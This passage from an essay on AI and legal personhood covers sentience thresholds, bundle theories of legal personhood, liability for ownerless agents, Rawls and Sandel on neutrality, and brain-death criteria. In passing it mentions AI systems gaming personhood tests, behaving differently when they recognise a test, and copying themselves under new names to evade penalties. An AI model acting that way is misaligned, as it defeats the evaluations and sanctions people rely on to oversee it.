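The test is worth using only in the middle row. In general, it helps when wrongly refusing protection is between 2 and 72 times as bad as wrongly granting it. Below that range, the committee does best to protect none of the agents, and above it, to protect all of them, including those that fail the test.

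Danaher reports that several philosophers think it worse to exclude a being that deserves moral concern than to include one that doesn't. That is plausible for a ban on cruelty. Smids points out that wrongly including a being can also harm others. People might give robots care and money that other people needed, or even risk their lives to save a robot.

The harm from an error also depends on the protection. Letting a chatbot end an abusive conversation does little harm if the chatbot feels nothing. Giving it a vote could do a great deal, especially if its owner can copy it. So the same test result might qualify a candidate for one protection but not another. This is a reason to set a separate threshold for each protection instead of asking once whether the candidate is a person.

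### What makes a result an error

If the committee had defined a person as anything that passes the test, the 180 agents that passed would be persons and the 10 that failed would not, so neither result could be an error. The committee can call these results mistaken only if it thinks the test is supposed to detect something else. But it chose a working definition partly to avoid arguing about hidden facts.

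One possible reply is that it set aside only the question of what persons really are. Whether an agent understands a commitment is a narrower question that further tests may answer. An agent that agrees to deliver a report on Friday and then cannot say what it agreed to probably should not have passed. Danaher's example of the friend who fakes a limp works the same way.

The reply is less convincing for *c2*. Refusing to protect a slime mould that can learn does it no harm if it has no interests, but may do it great harm if it has them. The committee cannot estimate the harm of a wrongful refusal without some view about which beings can be harmed, and that is much of what people were arguing about.

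The error rates of a test for sentience are also hard to measure. Doctors can find out how often a blood test misses cancer by comparing its results with biopsies. Researchers have no equivalent check for sentience. They can compare a test's results with what human adults say they feel, but they have to assume that the test works similarly for fish or machines. The figure of 100 agents in 1,000 is known only because the example stipulates it.

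### Acting on the chance of sentience

Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, philosophers who work on animal and artificial minds, accept that there is a fact about whether a being is sentient and that we may not know it. They propose rules for acting under that uncertainty that don't require a definition of "person".

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be good enough to identify what might harm the being and to design precautions. He argues that policymakers should then consider precautions in proportion to the risk, and that panels of ordinary citizens should judge what is proportionate. He does not require a numerical probability of sentience.

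This approach has already influenced a law. Birch led a review of the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and in 2021 the British government added these animals to a bill on animal sentience without anyone having to decide whether an octopus is a person. The bill became law the next year.

Sebo is more willing to use numbers. He distinguishes a precautionary rule from one based on expected value. If a lobster has a 10% chance of being sentient, its pain counts fully under the first rule and a tenth as much under the second. He and Robert Long have argued that people should give at least some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and they suggest one in a thousand as the threshold. By the formula above, this threshold is right if wrongly ignoring the being is 999 times as bad as wrongly considering it. Giving a being a little consideration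 may require almost no sacrifice, so that ratio is less extreme than it sounds.

Both proposals can use evidence that ethical behaviourism leaves out. Smids notes that Sebo is less confident about a robot lobster than about a real one that behaves identically, because the real lobster shares our evolutionary history. Gaming makes it harder to judge language models this way. Birch would put less weight on what the models write and look for deeper features of how they process information, but which features matter depends on disputed theories of consciousness.

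The two approaches can disagree about systems that exist in large numbers. Suppose a company runs a million copies of an agent, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sentient. The expected-value rule gives their combined interests the same weight as those of a thousand beings that are certainly sentient, although probably either all of the copies are sentient or none is. Birch would first ask whether there is enough evidence to treat the agent as a candidate for sentience, and if there isn't, the number of copies makes no difference.

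Neither proposal can replace every use of "person". A chance of sentience is a reason to avoid causing pain, but it does not establish a right to life or the legal capacity to sign a contract.

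## Personhood as a status given for a purpose

The law lets a company sign a contract without anyone first checking whether it understands anything. Under a status definition, personhood is also granted without such a check. Legislators who make a company a person can't be wrong about whether it has a mind, because they make no claim about that, but their decision can still be foolish or unjust.

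### What makes something a legal person

Most lawyers have treated whatever holds legal rights or duties as a legal person and everything else as a thing. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, calls this the orthodox view. Some versions require rights or duties, and others require both. Many continental European lawyers require only the legally conferred capacity to hold them. These differences can matter in court. In 2014 a New York court refused to give a chimpanzee the legal rights of a person, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. The same reasoning would exclude infants, who can't bear them either.

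Requiring only that a legal person have rights or duties seems safer, but who qualifies then depends on what a right is. On the interest theory, a being has a right if somebody's duty serves its interests. On the will theory, it has a right if it can choose to enforce or waive somebody's duty. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a right on both theories, because the money is good for him and he can demand it or waive the debt. A dog protected by a cruelty law has a right only on the interest theory, so on that theory the orthodox view makes the dog a legal person, which few lawyers would accept. The will theory excludes the dog, but it also excludes infants, who can't enforce or waive anything. *Why Things Can Hold Rights* adds that the interest theory gives rights to foetuses wherever the law protects them from certain abortions. A corporation is a person on either theory, since it at least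 has duties, such as paying tax.

Kurki's own bundle theory treats legal personhood as a cluster of separable "incidents", which are particular rights, duties and legal powers. A being is a legal person if it holds enough of them, and no single one is essential. The main incidents apply to the three cases roughly as follows:

| Incident | Corporation | Infant | Dog protected by a cruelty law |
|---|---|---|---|
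| Strong protection of life, liberty and body | has no body | yes | no, only from some cruelty |
| Can own property | yes | yes | usually no |
| Nobody can own it | people own its shares | yes | no |
| Can sue, at least through a representative | yes | yes | usually no |
| Can be the victim of a crime in law | yes, for example of theft | yes | usually no |
| Can make its own contracts | yes, through its officers | no | no |
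| Answers for its own wrongs | yes | no | no |

On this theory the corporation is a legal person. The infant is a "passive" one, who has a person's protections but needs someone else to exercise her rights. The dog has legal rights without being a person. Some cases fall in between. In some US states an owner can leave money in trust for a pet, so the pet arguably owns property. A medieval outlaw had lost the law's protection, but nobody could own him, so he was neither a person nor a thing.

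In *Shaving Ockham*, Fasel thinks the bundle theory is more complicated than it needs to be. He suggests that a legal person is simply a holder of fundamental rights, meaning protections of basic interests that other people's interests cannot easily outweigh and that someone can enforce in court. This definition correctly includes the infant and excludes the dog, and he counts corporations because many countries give them a right to property. His definition is simpler if we only want to know who is a legal person, but the bundle theory is more useful to a legislator because it lists what she can grant separately.

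An example from Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) shows the advantage of the bundle theory. Suppose people come to think household robots feel pain, and a legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act against the worst cruelty to them. If the robots' interests matter, the orthodox view combined with the interest theory implies that the Act immediately makes them legal persons. On the bundle theory, the Act gives them only one modest right. Under that theory, they would probably be persons if nobody could own them any more and the law treated trying to shut one down as attempted homicide.

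### Bundles of obligations

Leibo and colleagues also treat personhood as a bundle, but put more emphasis on how freely a community can rearrange it. They define a person as an "addressable bundle of obligations". The obligations include what the entity owes others (its responsibilities) and what others owe it (its rights). An entity is addressable if others can identify it, communicate with it and make it face the consequences of what it does. A human being is addressable through a body and a name, and a company through its registered office.

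Leibo and colleagues model their approach on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on property. While economists had argued over whether private owners or the state should control shared resources, Ostrom studied how communities actually managed them, for example how farmers ran their irrigation systems. She and Edella Schlager found that ownership is a set of separable rights, so someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. Leibo and colleagues want to treat personhood the same way. An AI agent might be able to make contracts, and pay penalties for breaking them, without being able to vote. In one of their examples, a "Chartered Autonomous Entity" has the rights to own property, make contracts and exist indefinitely. In return, it must keep to its stated mandate, be transparent, avoid harm to the wider system and maintain itself.

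Leibo and colleagues decline to list the properties that would qualify an AI system for personhood. They think nobody has discovered what a person is, and that people have changed the concept whenever a new need arose. So they ask which obligations it would be useful to assign. Suppose a woman's will names an AI system trained on her writings as her executor. Her family needs it to be competent, faithful to her wishes and hard to manipulate. Whether it has conscious intentions makes no difference to how well it does the job, so Leibo and colleagues would set that question aside.

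This is convincing about executors. Capacities still matter, but as evidence that the arrangement will work, since there is no point in letting a system make contracts it can't keep. It is much less convincing about welfare, because the executor's ability to suffer would matter a great deal to the executor even if it made no difference to the family.

### The ship, the river and the agent without an owner

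A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law therefore lets a claimant sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owners don't appear and pay, sell it or its cargo to cover the claim. Leibo and colleagues describe this as treating the ship as a person so that claimants have a defendant they can reach.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, deny that suing a ship makes it a person. American courts have heard cases against 422 casks of wine and against packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness, and the powders did not gain legal standing as a result. The procedure gives the court power over an object whose owners are absent or unknown, and the court's ruling binds everyone with an interest in it. The bundle theory supports their view, since a ship can't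 own anything or make a contract, and people own it. Leibo and colleagues could reply that a ship has a very small bundle, but a definition of "person" that includes casks of wine is too broad to be very useful.

The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of struggle by local Māori. The Act granting this status calls the river Te Awa Tupua, "an indivisible and living whole", and includes its physical and metaphysical elements. In Māori legal thought, as Leibo and colleagues explain it, the river is an ancestor that has already done its part by shaping the lives of its people, who owe it care in return. The river's status is about these duties owed to it, whereas the ship's is about its own obligations to others.

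Alexander and colleagues think the legal person here is an organisation whose rights and duties concern the river. Parliament could abolish the legal person and the river would remain, so the two can't be the same thing. Kurki thinks a legal person must have interests, and whether the river has any depends on whether the Act's description of it is true. A secular lawyer could accept that the Act is valid but explain it as doing something other than making a river a person. People have protected the river without settling this question, and their agreement resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

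In the third case, which is imaginary, someone builds an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. The owner dies, and the agent carries on for years before it causes harm. Leibo and colleagues propose making such an agent a legal person, so that a court could seize its capital or "arrest" its software. They don't think requiring every agent to have a responsible owner would be enough, because owners die and some will hide.

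The court may not need a new legal person for this, since it could seize the agent's money as it seizes a ship's cargo. Legal status would add that the agent could own the money in its own name, make binding contracts and owe whatever the seized money didn't cover. This would help anyone who trades with the agent, but only if the agent can still be found. Leibo and colleagues admit that an agent facing a penalty could copy itself and start again under a new name, as some company directors do with "phoenix" companies. They would require agents to register and perhaps put up a deposit, and they want the companies that supply the underlying models to refuse service to sanctioned agents.

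The penalty also has to influence the agent. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* points out that it can do so even if the agent doesn't care about itself. If the agent is pursuing a goal and can foresee that breaking the law will get it switched off, it has a reason to obey, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off.

### Was a slaveholding society mistaken?

If a community's recognition is what makes someone a person, then enslaved people were not persons in societies that refused to recognise them, and those societies apparently made no mistake.

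This description of the law is roughly right, but the law was less consistent than it suggests. In the American South before the Civil War, slaves were property for most purposes, but courts could convict them of crimes and they could appeal. Kurki notes that holding slaves criminally responsible protected their owners, as well as everyone else, from crimes by slaves. Slave law in effect unbundled personhood, giving slaves a person's liability without most of a person's protection, because that suited the people who wrote it. A bundle of liabilities and protections can therefore solve its designers' problem very well and still be monstrous.

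In *Dred Scott* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. The legal philosopher John Finnis, whom Kurki quotes, thinks such law rested on a mistake about who is a person. He argues that law exists for the sake of persons, so the judges should have begun with a true account of who the persons are and interpreted the Constitution to fit that account as far as they could. Alexander and colleagues draw a related distinction between corporate persons, which the law creates, and human persons, who exist whether or not the law recognises them.

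Finnis's criticism of *Dred Scott* gives the answer most people want about slavery. But he makes the same criticism of *Roe v. Wade*, because the court held that foetuses are not persons under the Constitution. Many people who agree with him about *Dred Scott* think he is wrong about *Roe*, and defining personhood as a status was supposed to let them avoid that argument.

Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism, though they do not discuss *Dred Scott*. They prefer not to talk about moral truths at all, whereas a relativist thinks there are moral truths that vary from one culture to another. They think people can still criticise one of a community's norms by appealing to the community's other norms, to another community's norms, or to the harm the norm does. In their history of the idea of dignity, people learned from terrible experience how easy it is to justify cruelty to a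 group once others describe its members as mere means, and now use the word "dignity" to rule out such justifications.

The pragmatist's best reply draws on these materials. She can say that slaveholders contradicted themselves when they put a man on trial as a responsible agent and then sold him as livestock. She can also point to the suffering slavery caused, and say that our idea of a person is better than theirs because we formed it with such cases in mind.

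A slaveholder could escape the charge of contradiction by abolishing slaves' right to appeal and treating them as property throughout. The argument from suffering works only if the slaves' suffering counts, which slaveholders denied or discounted. The pragmatist can answer that it counts by our norms, and she can condemn slavery by those norms as firmly as anyone, but she then has no reply to a slaveholder who condemns abolition by his own. Leibo and colleagues make this problem worse by adopting the principle that a theory is untenable if it "declares most people to be irrational or immoral". Where most people approved of slavery, that principle would have counted against the abolitionists.

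So the view needs some standard, independent of a community's conventions, for judging that community. It would be enough to say that harm to any being counts, whether or not the community recognises that being. DeGrazia and Millum's account of moral status already includes something like this, and someone can accept it without a theory of what persons really are or a position on whether a foetus has a rational nature. The community would still decide who is a legal person, but it could be wrong about whom it ought to recognise.

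### Rights given for other people's convenience

Kurki distinguishes two reasons for making something a legal person. We may do it for the being's own sake, as with an infant, or because doing so is useful to others, as with a company. A right given for the second reason seems as if it would be withdrawn as soon as it became inconvenient.

There can be good reason to respect a status given for a purpose even when violating it would be profitable. A government short of money might like to seize a profitable company's factory, but a company's right to its property is useful only if investors can rely on it, so the government has a reason to respect that right. The same would be true of AI agents that owned property. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that penalties could deter such agents, because the agents would have something to lose. Penalties would deter them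 only if their property was safe as long as they behaved.

A right justified only by convenience loses its justification when it stops being useful. When a legislature abolishes a type of company, it may wrong the shareholders, but not the company. Another of Leibo and colleagues' sample bundles, the "Temporary Autonomous Entity", has a duty to delete itself under specified conditions. If the agent has no interests, its deletion is like a lease running out, but if it has interests, other people have given it a duty to die at a time that suits them. We can't tell from the bundle whether the agent has interests.

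On welfare, they want regulators to focus on reducing conflict between human beings rather than on the "putative feelings of artifacts". They have good reason for this, since a company can make a product seem vulnerable in order to sell it. But under this policy an AI system that could suffer would get protection only if enough people were fond of it.

Lawmakers can make a right harder to withdraw, for instance by putting it in a constitution or by appointing an independent guardian who can sue. They are unlikely to do this for a being unless they think that taking the right away would wrong it or somebody else. The people of the Whanganui have such a reason, because they would still believe they owed the river their care even if a dam would make everyone in the valley richer.

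### Would it shield companies from liability?

When a passenger complained that Air Canada's chatbot had given him wrong information about a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites as a direct refusal to treat an AI system as separate from the company behind it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and her colleagues, among others, have objected that legal personhood for AI would give companies this defence, because they could tell victims to sue the AI agent instead.

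Some proposals would openly limit the liability of the companies behind AI systems. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes one in which an AI system would be a legal person with compulsory insurance, and its human creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. A company that was merely careless would then owe its victims nothing. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" for AI agents, based on Roman law. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and owed the slave's creditors no more than the fund contained. If an AI agent with a fund of $100,000 causes a loss of $500,000, and the fund is also the limit of the company's liability, the victims bear the other $400,000 themselves.

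*Law at the Speed of AI* adds that nobody can jail an AI system. Nobody can jail a corporation either, but the law can reach the people behind it.

The reply is that the incidents of personhood can be separated, so a law can make an agent liable without excusing anyone else. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) draws on Kurki's theory to treat personhood as a set of legal positions that lawmakers can arrange to suit their purpose. They could require the agent's fund to pay first and the company running the agent to pay the rest, so the victims in the example would recover the full $500,000. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* likewise says that programmers and owners can still be responsible, at least if they intentionally build a system that commits crimes.

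This answers the objection in principle, but companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for the cap. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls the instrumental case for personality "double-edged" and notes that moral hazard is already a difficult problem in corporate law, because limited liability encourages people to take risks when others will bear the losses.

If the company stays fully liable, the purpose of the agent's personhood is also less clear. Compulsory insurance would provide the same fund, and *From Slaves to Synths?* points out that software already makes trades and negotiates contracts on behalf of humans without being a person. A 2019 set of European policy recommendations, cited in *Operational Agency*, advised leaving liability with existing persons.

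The case for legal status is strongest for agents with no owner. But a special rule for them would tempt companies to abandon an agent just before claims were made, so whoever released the agent would have to stay liable. The rule would then matter only when that person was dead, bankrupt or impossible to trace. Someone who wants to avoid being traced is unlikely to register an agent and pay a deposit. Leibo and colleagues rely on model suppliers to refuse service to unregistered agents, but anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open model without a supplier.

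Refusing to make AI systems persons may not prevent the problem either. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American statutes let the founders of a limited liability company write an operating agreement that gives legal effect to what an algorithm does. Software could then direct the company. If he is right, laws that only deny personhood to AI systems, like those some US states have enacted, might not stop this, because the legal person would be the company.

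## Whether a working definition can be neutral between metaphysical views

Those who argue for a working definition of "person" assume that people can share it while disagreeing about what persons are. For example, a Māori elder and a secular lawyer can both obey the Act that made the Whanganui River a legal person, even if only the elder believes that the river is an ancestor. John Rawls tried to show how citizens might set such disagreements aside, but Michael Sandel argued that they can't do so on the gravest questions.

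### Rawls's political conception of the person

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1985) sought principles of justice that citizens of a democracy could share while disagreeing about religion and philosophy. After the wars that followed the Reformation, Catholics and Protestants gradually learned to live under the same laws without agreeing about salvation. Rawls proposed to extend this toleration to philosophy. He thought that a state could get everyone to accept a single religious or philosophical view only by force, so its public principles should not depend on any such view. He presented his conception of justice as one that free people could agree on, without claiming that it was true.

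His definition of a person starts from the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation. Cooperation needs fair terms, which each participant can reasonably accept if everyone else does, and it needs participants who have something to gain. So a person, for political purposes, is someone who can take a full part in such a society over a complete life. This requires two "moral powers":

- a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from the fair terms of cooperation;
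- a capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what is valuable in life.

People need a sense of justice to keep an agreement that no longer benefits them, and a conception of the good to have aims that an agreement could serve. In Rawls's account, citizens are free because they have these two powers, and equal because each has enough of them to take a full part in society. An unusually fine sense of justice might make someone a better judge, but it would not give her more rights.

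A Catholic might accept this definition because she believes that God gave people these powers, and a Kantian because he bases dignity on rational autonomy. A third citizen might have no wider theory but think the definition a fair basis for living with her neighbours. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Each of them accepts the definition for moral reasons and would keep to it even if their side became strong enough to impose its views, which makes the agreement more than a truce.

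Rawls gives the example of Saul of Tarsus, who became Paul the Apostle on the road to Damascus. Paul's aims and loyalties changed so much that his friends might have called him a different man. But in a modern democracy a convert keeps the same property and the same basic rights and duties. A court can decide who owns Paul's house without deciding whether he is a soul, a body or a chain of memories.

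Rawls admitted that his definition might contain some metaphysics, since treating people as responsible agents may already presuppose something about them. But he thought any presupposition would be too general to favour Descartes over Kant, or materialists over idealists. This is plausible for the adults he had in mind, but he set aside people whose disabilities are too severe for them to cooperate in the usual sense.

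The definition is much less neutral about newborns, who cannot yet exercise either power. Anyone who applies it to them has to take a side on whether potential counts, and the answer will also affect embryos.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on its grounds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people can often manage with less agreement than Rawls wanted. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they can't agree about something abstract, they move to something more particular.

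Suppose a research committee has to decide whether scientists may force an orangutan to take part in a memory study. One member thinks the orangutan is a person. Another thinks only human beings are persons but hates to see animals suffer. A third mainly worries that a frightened animal will produce useless data. All three can vote for a rule that the orangutan may walk away, and can give the reason that forcing it would frighten it for no benefit. They don't need a definition of "person", which suggests that Sunstein's method is often an alternative to a working definition.

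People can also agree on an abstract phrase and leave the particulars for later. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, says that this is how people with deep disagreements manage to write constitutions, and gives "freedom of speech" as an example. "Person" works similarly in the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the states to take any person's life without due process of law. Nearly all Americans accept that sentence, partly because it leaves open whether a foetus is a person, so it can't help a court that has to decide that question.

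People with different theories can agree on particulars only when their theories happen to lead to the same result, or to results close enough for a compromise, as they do in the orangutan's case. If one member of a committee thinks an operation is murder and another thinks it is ordinary medical care, turning to particulars won't help them agree.

### Sandel's objection

Sandel (1994), in *Political Liberalism*, a review of the book in which Rawls developed his view, argues that people cannot neutrally set aside a grave moral question. His argument has roughly these steps:

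1. People set a moral question aside to secure something valuable, such as cooperation on terms of mutual respect.
2. This is reasonable only if what they secure outweighs any wrong that they permit by doing so.
3. Whether they permit a wrong, and how great it is, depends on the answer to the question.
4. So anyone who thinks it reasonable to set the question aside is already relying on an answer to it.

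Abortion is one of Sandel's two examples. If the Catholic Church is right about the foetus, abortion is morally equivalent to murder. A defender of abortion rights would then have to show why toleration and women's equality should prevail despite what Sandel puts at 1.5 million deaths a year. Someone who finds it obvious that these values should prevail probably does not believe the Church's doctrine. Sandel does not oppose abortion rights. He thinks there is a moral difference between an early foetus and a child, and that supporters of abortion rights have to argue for it instead of claiming to be neutral.

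The other example is slavery. In 1858 Senator Stephen Douglas wanted the national government to take no position on slavery and let the people of each territory decide. He thought this was the only way to hold the country together, and said he did not care whether the people voted slavery "up" or "down". Abraham Lincoln replied that only a man who saw nothing wrong in slavery could consistently say he did not care.

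The fourth step is slightly too strong, because someone may set a question aside while being unsure of the answer. She can weigh the possible wrong by the probability that the Catholic doctrine is true, as a committee can when it is unsure whether an AI agent has some capacity. If the wrong would be a hundred times as great as the benefit of setting the question aside, she doesn't have to deny the doctrine to justify this, but she does have to think it less than 1% likely. A Catholic who believes the doctrine is unlikely to regard that as neutral.

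### How far the Rawlsian replies go

One reply is that political values apply to laws and institutions, and religious values to private life, so they never compete. Sandel answers that Rawls would then have no need to claim that political values normally outweigh the others. Also, someone who believes that abortion kills a child won't accept that it is a private matter.

Another reply is that Douglas's plan was not the kind of agreement Rawls wanted. Rawls sought terms that treat everyone as free and equal, and he took it as settled that any acceptable conception of justice must reject slavery. Sandel accepts that this reply works now, because the Civil War and the civil rights movement changed what Americans take for granted. But Rawls draws his conception from ideas in the public culture of a democracy. In 1858 the Constitution let states count three-fifths of their slaves towards their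 seats in Congress and required the return of those who escaped, so an appeal to American political culture at the time might well have favoured Douglas.

Sandel underrates how much Rawls's two moral powers would have helped the case against slavery. Enslaved people plainly had both, and the Southern courts that convicted them of crimes implicitly recognised the first, a capacity for a sense of justice. Anyone who accepted Rawls's definition in 1858 would therefore have had to condemn slavery, even if the surrounding culture approved of it. But Rawls could not easily have explained to a slaveholder why he should accept the definition. The definition helps even less with abortion, because the foetus can't exercise either power and the dispute is about whether that matters.

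The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a better reply in his review of a later book by Sandel for The New York Review of Books. He distinguishes "first-order" principles, such as beliefs about abortion itself, from "second-order" principles about which of those beliefs may justify the use of state power. He writes that, on the liberal view, someone can defend abortion rights without proving the Catholic position false. Sandel disagreed in a letter quoted by First Things (2006), insisting that anyone who defends the right to abortion implicitly denies that the foetus is a person. In their published exchange, Nagel says that he is not neutral about the foetus either. He asks whether there is a further reason against a ban that a devout Catholic could accept without changing her mind about abortion.

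A person can have reason not to act on a belief she still holds. A judge who is certain that a man is guilty may still have to exclude a confession that the police beat out of him. The rule she follows concerns how the state may use its power, so she can follow it without assuming that he is innocent. Similarly, a Catholic could believe that abortion is killing but that the state may not enforce a doctrine that many of her neighbours reasonably reject.

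But people keep such rules only while they can tolerate the results, and they do not apply them to every disagreement. Michael Tooley has argued carefully that newborns have no right to life, and almost nobody concludes that the law should leave infanticide to the parents' conscience. A Catholic who thinks a foetus matters as much as a newborn will ask why the law should treat the two disputes differently. A liberal can point out that only abortion involves a pregnant woman's body, which is true whatever the status of the foetus. If the liberal says instead that people can reasonably disagree about foetuses but not newborns, the Catholic can fairly object that this takes a side. Nagel's reply shows that the Catholic could accept a liberal abortion law without contradicting herself, but not that she would be unreasonable to reject it.

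### A person who feels nothing

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, apply Rawls's definition to AI. They argue that a system stipulated to have no experiences of any kind could still have both moral powers. It would then be a person in Rawls's sense, with claims of justice on everyone else. They do not think any current system has these powers, and engineers would probably have to build them in deliberately. A language model alone wouldn't qualify, because a person has to keep commitments and aims over time. The candidate is a model together with software that gives it memory and lasting dispositions.

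Howells-Whitaker and Lazar begin with the sense of justice. Understanding and applying principles are cognitive skills, which citizens normally acquire during their education. Rawls also requires people to act *from* the principles and not merely in accordance with them, which sounds like a requirement about inner motives. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think its purpose is to exclude people who comply only while it suits them. On this reading, a person's commitment must survive a change of circumstances, which researchers can test. For example, they could put an AI system in the majority in some votes and the minority in others, and see whether it keeps to the same principles. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might recognise the test and behave differently outside it.

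To illustrate a conception of the good, they imagine an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether it makes her happy. Rawls has no reason to exclude her view of what matters, so a conception of the good need not be about feelings. An AI system might likewise aim to advance some branch of science, and revise that aim after reflection. Money would help it, since it could buy computing power. Rawls also held that wanting something more intensely does not give a citizen a stronger claim to it.

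The artist can still feel something, though, and many people think that nothing can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that several theories of welfare include goods that nobody has to feel, such as knowledge or the satisfaction of a desire. Rawls's definition cannot exclude those theories without taking sides. A critic might add that the system would be indifferent to its own supposed good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that it is paternalistic to tell an agent that its chosen aims cannot be good for it. This reply seems to assume what it needs to prove, because paternalism wrongs someone by overriding her judgement about her own life, and the critic doubts that the system is someone who can be wronged.

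### Whether to add a sentience condition

Legislators could avoid this result by adding sentience to Rawls's definition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue against doing so, partly because it would bring back the controversy that Rawls wanted to avoid. Even if everyone agreed that persons must be sentient, people who hold different theories of sentience would still disagree about which AI systems are sentient.

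Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also argue that sentience contributes nothing to the cooperation on which Rawls based his definition. They imagine AI systems that have worked alongside people, kept every rule and helped to produce a surplus. The people then announce that the systems will get no share because they have no feelings. The systems could ask how anyone knows this, and what difference feelings would have made to their work or their honesty. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think the people could give an answer that the systems could reasonably accept.

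The next argument against a sentience condition is that it would make moral status change out of proportion to sentience. Suppose an upgrade made one of these systems as sentient as a shrimp and changed nothing else. Under the condition, the system would go from the moral status of a chair to that of a full citizen, which seems far too much for so small a change. Legislators could require something closer to human sentience, but then a system with both moral powers and a dolphin's capacity for joy and suffering might fall just short and have no claims as a citizen.

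The shrimp example is less persuasive than it looks, because a small change can have a large effect when it completes a set of conditions, as when a medical student passes her last exam. Rawls's account has the same feature, since he requires only a minimum degree of each moral power. A system just below that minimum would not be a person, and a tiny improvement would make it a full citizen.

The argument about the surplus is harder to answer, but it doesn't settle the matter. A tractor also helps to produce a surplus, and nobody owes it a share. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can reply that a tractor has no aims that a share would advance. The argument then depends on whether aims give a system any claim if it cannot care about achieving them, which is the point the two sides dispute.

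The most serious objection is that leaving sentience out is not neutral either. People who base moral status on sentience would have to let money and political power go to beings that, in their view, cannot benefit from them, leaving less for people who do suffer. Sandel's argument applies here too, because setting sentience aside is reasonable only if little would be lost should it turn out to be what matters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar place the burden of proof on those who want to require sentience, but their opponents could just as fairly place it on them.

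They think it may be defensible to add the condition, abandon Rawls's definition, give artificial persons the same rights as human beings, or accept them as persons on terms that nobody has yet worked out. They tentatively prefer new terms, because artificial persons would differ from us in what counts as the same individual and in what they need to go on existing. Modest terms would also be easier to agree on. Someone who would never let a machine without feelings vote might not mind letting it own the computer it runs on.

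### A test for neutrality

These disputes suggest a general test. A definition is neutral for a given decision only if every party could accept its verdicts without giving up their own view. Accepting a verdict means following it as a rule, as the secular lawyer follows the Whanganui Act, without necessarily believing that it describes what persons are. A party can't do this if their own view implies that following the rule would be seriously wrong. Rawls's definition passes when the decision is whether a convert keeps his house, but fails when it is whether to permit abortion. It would probably also fail if legislators used it to give votes to AI systems without feelings.

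A rule can fail this test and still be right. No slaveholder could have accepted abolition without giving up his view that slavery was just. The test also doesn't determine whose acceptance counts. Douglas could present his plan as a compromise because slaves had no say in it. Foetuses and apes cannot accept or refuse a rule, so at most the test shows whether the people who disagree about them can accept the same one.

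Bare retention may be neutral, since anyone can observe whether a past event still affects what something does, but its neutrality depends on the rule and on how much memory the definition requires. Fertilisation changes an egg in a way that affects everything it does afterwards, so a fertilised egg is a person-R if any lasting change is enough, but not if the definition requires learning.

| Rule | Who could not accept it |
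|---|---|
| A company must warn users before deleting a person-R | probably nobody |
| Nobody may destroy a person-R (any lasting change counts) | people who think that couples may discard embryos |
| Anyone may destroy what is not a person-R (learning required) | people who think that embryos are persons |
| Nobody may experiment on a being with a life story against its will | almost nobody at present |
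| Only beings with a life story have a right to life | most people, because of newborns |

The rule about warnings would pass with almost any definition because it requires so little of anyone. But for a rule about what people may destroy, the committee has to choose a grade of memory, and that choice settles the dispute about embryos.

Defining personhood by narrative identity is more neutral when a rule uses the definition only to include beings. A rule might, for example, protect beings with a life story from forced experiments. The beings that clearly have one are human adults and older children, whom nearly everyone already wants to protect. A Catholic can accept this rule because it leaves her free to argue for protecting embryos as well. A Buddhist who denies that there is a lasting self can accept it too, provided that having a life story means only thinking of oneself in a certain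 way, even if mistakenly. A rule that gives *only* such beings a right to life excludes newborns and probably many people with severe dementia, and the Catholic would have to give up her view to accept it.

Even the rule about experiments is neutral only as long as every being with a life story can also feel. If someone built an AI system that had a life story but no feelings, the rule would obstruct research that people who base moral status on sentience think harms nobody. They might accept this if the research was trivial, but probably not if it could cure a disease.

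## How law fixed lines for death and the embryo

Lawmakers have set observable lines for when a patient on a ventilator is dead and for how long researchers may grow a human embryo in the laboratory. They did so without agreeing on what a person is, and they kept both lines for decades.

### The Harvard criteria

American courts used to assume that people die when their heart and breathing stop. In 1957 a car crash in Arkansas killed Hugh Smith at the scene and left his wife Lucy unconscious until she died 17 days later. A petitioner argued that both had died in the crash because they lost their "power to will" at the same instant. The state supreme court rejected this, saying that someone who is breathing is not dead, even if unconscious.

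A Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher discussed the case in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968). By then a ventilator could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working for good. The committee wanted doctors to declare such patients dead if they showed:

- no awareness of anything and no response even to intense pain;
- no movement for an hour, and no attempt to breathe when doctors switched off the ventilator for three minutes;
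- no reflexes, with pupils fixed and wide;
- a flat electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), where doctors had the equipment.

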